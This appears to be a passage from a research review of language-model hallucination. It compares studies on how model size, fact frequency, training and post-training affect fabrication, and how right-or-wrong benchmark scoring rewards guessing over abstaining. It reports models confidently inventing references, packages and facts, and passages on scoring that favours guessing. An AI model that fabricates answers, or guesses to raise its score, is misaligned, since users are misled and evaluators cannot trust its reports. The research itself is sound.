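Smith and colleagues measured the effects of size and frequency together. They asked 38 models for just a list of ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and an automated service checked the answers against bibliographic databases. The models refused only one of the 912 requests, so abstention hardly affects the results.

For 16 models that use all their parameters for every token, the team fitted the formula

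quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19).

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A quality of 1 means the references are real, relevant and correct in every detail. The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality, and model size matters more than the topic. The table gives its predictions for the rarest and one of the most common topics.

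| Parameters | Predicted quality, 32 works on the topic | Predicted quality, 1.2 million works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.81 |

The underlying counts show the same trend. In the Llama family, the share of references that the service could not verify fell from 42% at 8 billion parameters to 18% at 70 billion and 13% at 405 billion. Reviewers checked a sample by hand and found that 97% of such references were not real.

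The models could choose which papers to name, so this task is closer to the free generation of Miao and Kearns than to a direct question. A model can do well by naming famous papers, and the smaller models relied on this more. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, against 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model. The difference between the two would probably be larger on questions about particular obscure papers.

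The smallest models did little more than fill in a template. Eight of nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. The 236 references from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. These models resemble the biography models that had learned which universities exist but not who attended them.

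We can't calculate from the fitted numbers how many extra exposures would have the same effect as using a larger model. Smith and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they used the number of scholarly works as a stand-in for frequency. A topic with ten times as many works also has more separate facts to learn, so each fact may appear less than ten times as often. Training also matters, since models with the same number of parameters differed in quality by up to 0.23.

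The general trend nevertheless appears in other tests. Ye and colleagues found that accuracy rose with model size for every type of question they tested, and Roy and colleagues found the same for trivia questions with Pythia models.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports an apparent exception. It studies errors in which a common association displaces a rarer one, using Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and several other models with up to 13 billion. The hallucination rate rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size, and it also rose when the common association was more popular relative to the rare one.

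Both findings can be true, because a larger model may recall more facts overall and still be more likely to fall back on a strong association when two facts compete. Tong and colleagues found a similar effect of frequency when they taught models unevenly about pairs of fictional people. The result is a reason not to assume that every kind of misrecall becomes rarer with size.

### Larger models still invent

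In the knowledge-graph experiments, the best models rarely got a training fact wrong but still fabricated answers for at least half of the unseen facts. Unlike those models, web-trained assistants can answer that something does not exist.

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested this on 17 models with known parameter counts, using 270 programming requests that nobody can fulfill. Some requests involve plausible but nonexistent packages and features, such as a package called "serde_ultra". Others ask for something theoretically impossible, such as an algorithm that breaks a proven limit.

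| Size group | Fabrication on impossible tasks | Fabrication on nonexistent packages and features |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 84% | 88% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% |
| 80 billion and more (5 models) | 32% | 61% |

The decline for nonexistent packages and features is smaller, and its correlation with size is just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). All four small models date from 2023 or 2024 and all five large ones from 2025 or 2026, so newer training methods could account for part of the decline.

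A comparison within one family avoids this problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters share a training recipe, and both fabricated on 46% of all requests. On nonexistent packages and features, the smaller model fabricated 79% of the time and the larger 80%. However, the smaller model uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token, and the larger only 5.1 billion. The comparison therefore shows that adding stored parameters did not reduce fabrication, but it is weaker evidence about models that differ widely in both stored and active parameters.

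By contrast, the larger Qwen2.5-Coder model fabricated less often, on 37% of all requests at 32 billion parameters compared with 69% at 7 billion. These totals include the theoretically impossible tasks, on which larger models improve more, so the improvement on nonexistent packages may be smaller.

A model can recognize an impossible task by applying a theorem it learned from textbooks, but to recognize that a plausible package name is invented, it would need something close to a complete list of real packages. Even the largest model tested, with 671 billion parameters, fabricated on all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. A better result is possible, however: MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, fabricated on only 31% of the requests about nonexistent packages and features.

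Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, separates the two kinds of error for questions about documents in the prompt. Roig generated the documents from a database with templates, much as in the biography testbeds. Some questions asked for facts in the documents, while others asked about entities or details that the documents did not contain. This tests claims about supplied text, so it is only an analogy to recall from the weights.

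| Model | Failed questions about facts in the documents | Fabrication about missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 12% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 6% | 21% |

These figures are for prompts of about 32,000 tokens, at the temperature that gave each model its highest overall accuracy. When the temperature is chosen to minimize fabrication instead, Llama 3.1 70B still has the highest rate in its family, at 50%. In both families, larger models were much better at finding facts that were present. As model size increased, fabrication about missing facts fell only slightly in the Qwen models and did not fall steadily in the Llama models.

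Ye and colleagues' results suggest that overconfidence about unseen facts also persists. They asked each question several times and measured how often a model chose its most common answer. For a calibrated model, this share should be close to its accuracy. On web-based questions about entities in the training data, the 32-billion-parameter model chose its most common answer 90% of the time and was right 80% of the time. On questions about later events, it chose its most common answer 80% of the time and was right 44% of the time.

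The model was therefore less consistent about unseen facts, but still far more consistent than its accuracy justified. Zucchet and colleagues found the same combination in their biography model. On later events, the gap between consistency and accuracy was 40 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 36 points in the 32-billion-parameter one, so size made little difference. The filter exaggerates this gap because it kept only questions the models had failed. Sampling temperature also affects consistency.

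### Longer training on new text

Training the knowledge-graph models longer meant repeating the same triples, which reduced misrecall but eventually increased invention. Longer training on web text usually adds new documents instead, so it does not necessarily repeat a given fact more often.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* tested six checkpoints, or saved copies, of an OLMo model. The model learned much of its factual knowledge early, and the link between how often a fact appeared in the training data and how well the model recalled it grew stronger with further training. By 400,000 steps, the model had been trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens from Dolma, a corpus of about three trillion, so most of this text was probably not repeated.

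New documents still repeat common facts. At about 4 million tokens per step, a fact that appears once per billion tokens would be seen about 20 times in the first 5,000 steps and 1,700 times by step 400,000. A fact that appears only once in the corpus is seen once, however long the pass, and the model may forget it afterward. Training on more new text therefore widens the difference in exposure between common and rare facts, whereas repeating epochs multiplies every fact's exposures by the same factor.

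The result supports the claim that more exposures improve recall, but it does not test the effect of repeating a dataset or show how fabrication changes during training. Testing the latter would require asking successive checkpoints about people or things missing from the corpus and measuring both the false answers and the model's confidence. The experiment is feasible because the checkpoints and training data are public.

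### Training on rewritten Wikipedia

*It's All Training* (2026) describes models whose training data falls between that of the testbeds and ordinary web text. The researchers used other language models to turn 58,698 articles, most of them from Wikipedia, into about 80 billion tokens of questions, answers, reasoning and exercises, then trained models from scratch on this text alone. The facts are real and the language is varied, but the researchers know which articles the facts came from.

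To measure fabrication, the team asked each model what it knew about 500 of the Wikipedia entities. Another model split the answers into claims and compared them with the source articles. Precision is the share of correct claims among those that the article either supported or contradicted.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Claims supported | Claims contradicted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
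| 56 million | 180 billion | 16% | 22% | 43% |
| 321 million | 200 billion | 32% | 17% | 65% |
| 594 million | 158 billion | 42% | 11% | 79% |
| 13.2 billion (1.05 billion active) | 50 billion | 46% | 10% | 82% |

As in the testbeds, larger models made fewer false claims about the entities in their training data, and the largest was trained on the least text. The article neither supported nor contradicted 44% to 62% of the claims. Some of these could also be fabrications, so the precision figures may be too high.

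The paper concludes that predictions about capacity from controlled experiments hold for general-purpose models, but it does not measure how many bits its models store. A rough estimate suggests that a lack of storage space alone does not explain the trend. The source text has about 80 million tokens. If each contains about one bit of factual information, the smallest model would need to store about 80 million bits, which is within its capacity of 112 million at 2 bits per parameter. However, the model also had to learn several languages, arithmetic and reasoning, and Gu and colleagues showed that other text can keep a model from storing facts it has room for.

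To test for invention, the team asked the largest of these models about 600 Wikipedia articles that were not among the sources. The model abstained much more often on these entities (67%) than on those in the training data (20%), but it was still often wrong when it did answer. Its precision was 62%, compared with 82% for entities in the training data.

In the Wikipedia recipe, 20% of the questions used for memorization called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, while the biography data had no such examples. These examples may be why the model abstained so often, but the team did not train a version without them to test this.

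In the paper, OLMoE, a web-trained model with a similar number of active parameters, abstained on only 7% of the held-out entities. It had probably read about many of them, so the low rate doesn't show that it was more overconfident. Its precision was 81%, compared with 62% for the model that had not seen the articles.

The team also trained a 600-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, repeating the text for about 17 epochs, and then taught it to answer questions. It scored 16 to 17 points lower on multiple-choice tests than the model trained on the rewritten text. Varied wording may have helped the latter model, as it did with synthetic biographies, but the rewritten data also contained many more questions and exercises. The study does not report how often the model trained on repeated Wikipedia text fabricated.

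### Other differences between the models

Post-training, the further training that turns a model into an assistant, can change fabrication more than size does. In Roig's tests, the original 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fabricated on 57% of questions about missing facts, while a later version of the same size did so on 25%. Dasu and colleagues found a similar difference between two 32-billion-parameter models. Qwen2.5-Coder fabricated on 37% of the requests, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a reasoning model, did so on 68%. The testbed models had no post-training, whereas comparisons between finished assistants mix the effects of pretraining and post-training.

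Post-training may also teach models false claims. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) grouped questions by when in training a model generated the corresponding hallucination. Scores on these questions generally rose afterward, which the paper interprets as a sign of memorization. But for the last group in a Qwen3 model, the score had risen from 65 to about 78 several checkpoints before the model generated those hallucinations, so memorizing its own output cannot explain the whole increase.

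It is hard to tell misrecalls from inventions without knowing what was in the training data. Ye and colleagues could search the training text, but a search for exact names misses paraphrases and alternative names. Smith and colleagues could not search it at all, so a false reference in their study might be a distorted memory of a real paper or a complete invention.

The studies also count different things. A multiple-choice test records a wrong choice even if the model would have declined to answer an open question. Dasu and colleagues count code for a nonexistent package as a hallucination even when the model first warns that the package may not exist, and such cases made up 19% of the hallucinations they found. Prompt wording also affects the results, as requests for internal documentation produced 21 percentage points more fabrication than casual questions. With differences this large,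 rates from different studies cannot safely be compared directly, so the following table compares only the direction of each trend.

| Trend in the testbeds | Evidence from web-trained models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models recall frequent facts better | Accuracy rises with frequency in the OLMo studies, including that of Ye and colleagues, and with topic size in that of Smith and colleagues | Match |
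| Fabrication rises with the singleton rate | No study compares the singleton rate of a web corpus with fabrication | No evidence |
| Larger models misrecall less | Smith and colleagues find fewer false references; *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* finds more errors when facts compete | Match, with an exception |
| Invention remains common in models that misrecall little | Dasu and colleagues find a weak decline with size; Roig finds no steady decline in Llama models, for supplied documents | Partial match |
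| Models are less confident about unseen subjects, but still overconfident | Ye and colleagues find this pattern in OLMo 2 | Match in one model family |
| Longer training reduces misrecall | Recall improves across OLMo checkpoints, mostly with new text | Match for new text; no evidence for repeated epochs |
| Very long training increases invention | No study follows answers about unseen subjects across checkpoints | No evidence |

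## What the testbeds leave out and how that could change the result

Models in the testbeds fabricate even though their training data contain no false statements and no bluffing. This seems to contradict the explanation people often give, that models fabricate because they imitate the many mistakes and bluffs on the web.

The argument that models can hallucinate without false training data is strongest for misrecall. If a model has read only the correct university for a person but names a different one, it can't have copied a false statement about that person. Kalai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about invented facts mathematically, since their arbitrary-facts theorem assumes training data without errors. Miao and Kearns found that even simple bigram models fabricate.

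Models can therefore fabricate without copying falsehoods. Copying could still be an important cause of fabrication in web-trained models, whose training data contains many falsehoods. A model can also imitate how people write without copying any particular error.

### The training text always gives an answer

The biographies and triples always give a value, never "unknown". When tested on an unfamiliar name, the models continue the pattern by inventing a value, such as a birthplace. A critic could say that the models are faithfully imitating the format, so the researchers built in the behavior they later observed.

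This objection is right about the number of fabricated answers, since a model that has to name a university for someone who wasn't in its training data will nearly always be wrong.

The missing examples are a less obvious explanation for overconfidence. During the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues' model followed the format without becoming overconfident. But the missing examples may still contribute, because little in the later training teaches the model that some names don't determine an answer.

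For misrecall, the lack of abstentions explains why a model answers when its memory fails, but not why its memory fails.

### Abstentions in the theory

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai's team concludes that removing errors from the training data and adding abstentions would not prevent most hallucinations. In their theorem, the training text answers each question with some probability α and otherwise contains "I don't know". The correct answers are random, so the proof can treat those missing from the training data as if they were drawn after training. No training method can therefore make the model favor these answers over wrong ones, however many abstentions the data contain.

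Abstentions in the training text reduce fabrication in this setting. Suppose 20% of questions are about people whose birthdays never appear in the training data. If the text always gives an answer, a calibrated model invents a date for nearly all of these questions. If the text instead gives "I don't know" half the time for everyone (α = 0.5), the model does the same and fabricates on only about 10% of all questions. But it also answers "I don't know" half the time about people whose birthdays it has memorized.

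In this theory, an abstention reflects what the writer of the text did, not what the model has stored. Useful abstentions have to depend on the model's own knowledge, so the model has to depart from the frequencies in the text. The team accepts this and expects models that don't hallucinate to be poorly calibrated.

The theorem also doesn't cover people in the biography testbed whom the model never saw in training, so a model could abstain on all of them without contradicting it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether leaving out abstentions caused the model to invent facts.

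### Detectors as a limit on learned abstention

Hron and colleagues did not add abstentions to their data, but they treat the performance of their full token detector as an upper limit on how well a model could learn to abstain. The detector only has to recognize false answers, whereas a model fine-tuned to say "I don't know" also has to keep its other abilities.

The researchers note that the limit fails if learning to abstain and the model's other abilities reinforce each other. This seems more likely if the training data includes abstentions from the start, because the model could learn to separate known from unknown names while still storing the facts. The limit also depends on how well the researchers trained the detectors, and they acknowledge that other methods might have worked better.

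The detector results come from answers about subjects in the language model's training data, so they are evidence about whether a model could learn to withhold facts it misremembers. They provide little evidence about whether it could learn to abstain when asked about subjects absent from its training data. Hron and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning a model to refuse when it is uncertain may make it too cautious.

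### An experiment that could test the objection

No published study appears to have trained otherwise identical models from scratch on synthetic facts with and without "unknown" records. *It's All Training* comes close, since its training data included refusals, but it had no model trained without them for comparison. Liu and colleagues used fictional people to teach models to abstain, but those models had already been trained on web text.

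The biography testbed would suit such an experiment. One model would train on the usual biographies. A second would train on the same biographies plus enough "unknown" records to make up a tenth of all texts. These records would use the same templates, with the word "unknown" in place of each value. There are enough possible names for each record to be about a different new person, so the model could not succeed by memorizing a list of unknown people. A third model would train on the same number of "unknown" records, but about known people chosen at random, which is closer to the theory.

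The researchers would then measure how often each model answers "unknown" for strangers, meaning people who appear in no training text. A calibrated model that cannot tell strangers from known people would give "unknown" a probability of about 10% for everyone. The third model should do the same even if it can tell them apart, because its training data give it no reason to treat strangers differently.

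| Result for the second model | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| It answers "unknown" for strangers but misrecalls facts about known people as often as before | The missing examples explain the inventions but not the misrecalls |
| It answers "unknown" for strangers and for known people it would otherwise get wrong | The missing examples also explain why models answer when their memory fails |
| It answers "unknown" for strangers and for many known people it would otherwise get right | Abstention reduces fabrication at the cost of usable knowledge |
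| It gives "unknown" about 10% for everyone | The model has not learned to recognize strangers, and "unknown" records alone are not a remedy |

Such training seems likely to succeed at least partly, because the model of Zucchet and colleagues was already less confident about people it had not seen in training, and that gives training a signal to build on. Web-trained models also seem to use such a signal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that four models' stated confidence helped predict when they would abstain, even after controlling for a separate measure based on their answer probabilities.

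### Errors that models copy from people

The testbeds cannot show how often models copy falsehoods, because their data contain none. There is good evidence that web-trained models do copy them. TruthfulQA, a 2021 test by Lin, Hilton and Evans, asks questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. The largest models tested were generally the least truthful. Larger models usually misrecall less, so misrecall is unlikely to account for this result. Copying would explain it, because a model that predicts human text better will also reproduce popular mistakes better.

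Kalai and colleagues likewise list errors in the training text as a separate cause of false answers. They cite, among other evidence, a 2025 study by Alber and colleagues of medical models trained on planted misinformation. They add that post-training reduces some copied errors, such as conspiracy theories.

Copying false statements from the training data is a less convincing explanation for errors about obscure facts. When Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model repeating a false date it had read would probably give the same one each time. The prompt also asked for a date only if the model knew it, so the model could have abstained.

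Training on human writing may also encourage such guesses, because people who don't know someone's birthday seldom write about it. Web text therefore probably contains many more statements of birthdays than admissions of ignorance. The testbeds make this imbalance more extreme by leaving out "unknown" records. How much the imbalance in web text contributes to fabrication is unclear. Adding more human admissions of ignorance might not help much, because a writer's "I don't know" doesn't indicate what the model has stored.

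Correcting errors in the training text should reduce the misconceptions a model copies from it, but it would not stop the model from inventing a birthday for someone the text never mentions.

### Other simplifications

Hron and colleagues expect their qualitative results to hold for larger models trained on ordinary text, but they cannot rule out that much larger models gain new abilities that sharply reduce fabrication on unseen facts. Zucchet and colleagues defend their design by citing earlier evidence that small models trained on synthetic biographies store and use knowledge much as large models do. This evidence supports applying their findings about how recall works to large models, but not their error rates.

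The table gives the likely effect of adding each missing feature to a testbed.

| Missing feature | Likely effect on misrecall | Likely effect on invention |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase and natural repetition | Lower for common facts, little change for rare ones | Unclear |
| Facts that follow from other facts | Usually lower | Lower, because more guesses are right |
| Contradictory sources | Higher | Little direct effect |
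| Much larger models | Lower | Uncertain, probably a smaller decrease |
| Retrieval of documents | Lower | Lower when the search finds the answer |
| Post-training | Could go either way | Could go either way |

Hron and colleagues think repeating facts, as ordinary text does, probably reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues assume each fact can be written in only one way, and expect more errors if there are several ways. These views are compatible because Kalai and colleagues' theorem concerns facts missing from the data, while repetition helps a model recall facts that are present.

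Real facts are easier to guess than the attributes in the synthetic biographies, since a person's name may hint at their country of birth. Such hints make some guesses correct, but they also make the wrong ones more plausible. Learning many rules can also compete with storing arbitrary facts, as Xu and colleagues found.

Contradictory sources matter most when the wrong version is common. Suppose nine in ten texts give the correct year for an event and the rest all give the same wrong year. A model that matches these frequencies gives the wrong year 10% of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature 0. If the proportions are reversed, it is wrong 90% of the time at temperature 1 and always at temperature 0.

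With retrieval, a model searches for relevant documents before it answers. Hron and colleagues suggest that retrieval may be cheaper than training the very large models that seem necessary to keep misrecall low. Kalai and colleagues agree that search reduces hallucinations, but point out that it doesn't help with errors such as miscounting the letters in a word. When a search finds nothing useful, the model still has to guess or abstain, and post-training influences which it does.

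### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that fabrication persists after post-training partly because of how developers test their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero, so a model maximizes its expected score by never abstaining. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may give "I don't know" less credit than a fair answer with factual errors.

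*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* illustrates this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's results.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score if an error costs 1 point | Score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 | −2.10 |
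| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 | −0.46 |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini scores higher with either penalty, but a model that never answered would score zero and beat both.

The team's proposal is to choose a confidence threshold t, deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error, and state this rule in the prompt. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, which is a slip.) A model whose answer has a probability p of being correct can then expect a score of

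p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3.

If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, −3 for an error and 0 for abstaining, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of 4p − 3. This is positive only if p is above 0.75. The model should therefore give an answer that has a 90% chance of being correct, for an expected score of 0.6, and withhold one that has a 60% chance, which would have an expected score of −0.6. An equivalent rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for an error.

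Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some school exams do it. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty in the prompt and applying the rule to mainstream benchmarks. How cautious a model should be depends on the penalty, so the prompt has to include it. A few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing.

The team tried this by having Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. For GPT-5, accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and also helped the other three models. The team also reports an improvement with no penalty, but in that test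 the method picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

These results show that the choice of score can change which method looks better, but not how much of the fabrication in current models comes from scoring. The testbed models fabricate without any post-training, so scoring can't explain why fabrication begins, though it can help explain why it persists. Kalai's team makes the same distinction and attributes the origin of these errors to pretraining.

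### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Some evaluations now penalize errors. Kalai's team cites the "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. This corresponds to a rule of answering only when confidence is above 50%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also penalizes errors when comparing ways of training models to abstain.

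Stating the penalty does not guarantee that a model will adjust to it. In the team's test, the four models generally abstained more at higher thresholds, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all of them scored worse than a model that always abstains. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that the threshold had almost no effect on how often they abstained. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

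The models got 35% to 61% of the questions right when Moon told them never to abstain, so they were not simply ignorant of the answers. In another test, the prompt gave the probability that an answer was correct, and the models still barely adjusted to the threshold, so uncertainty about their own knowledge was not the only problem either. Moon's results lend some support to the objection about missing abstentions, because they show that the format of a reply can strongly affect whether a model abstains.

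Training against a penalty may work better than only stating it. Moon cites a 2025 study by Mohamadi and colleagues in which a single model responded weakly to a penalty stated in its prompt. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better at high penalties than a confidence cutoff applied from outside. But training a model for one penalty requires the developer to choose it in advance, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* acknowledges that users rarely specify how confident an answer should be.
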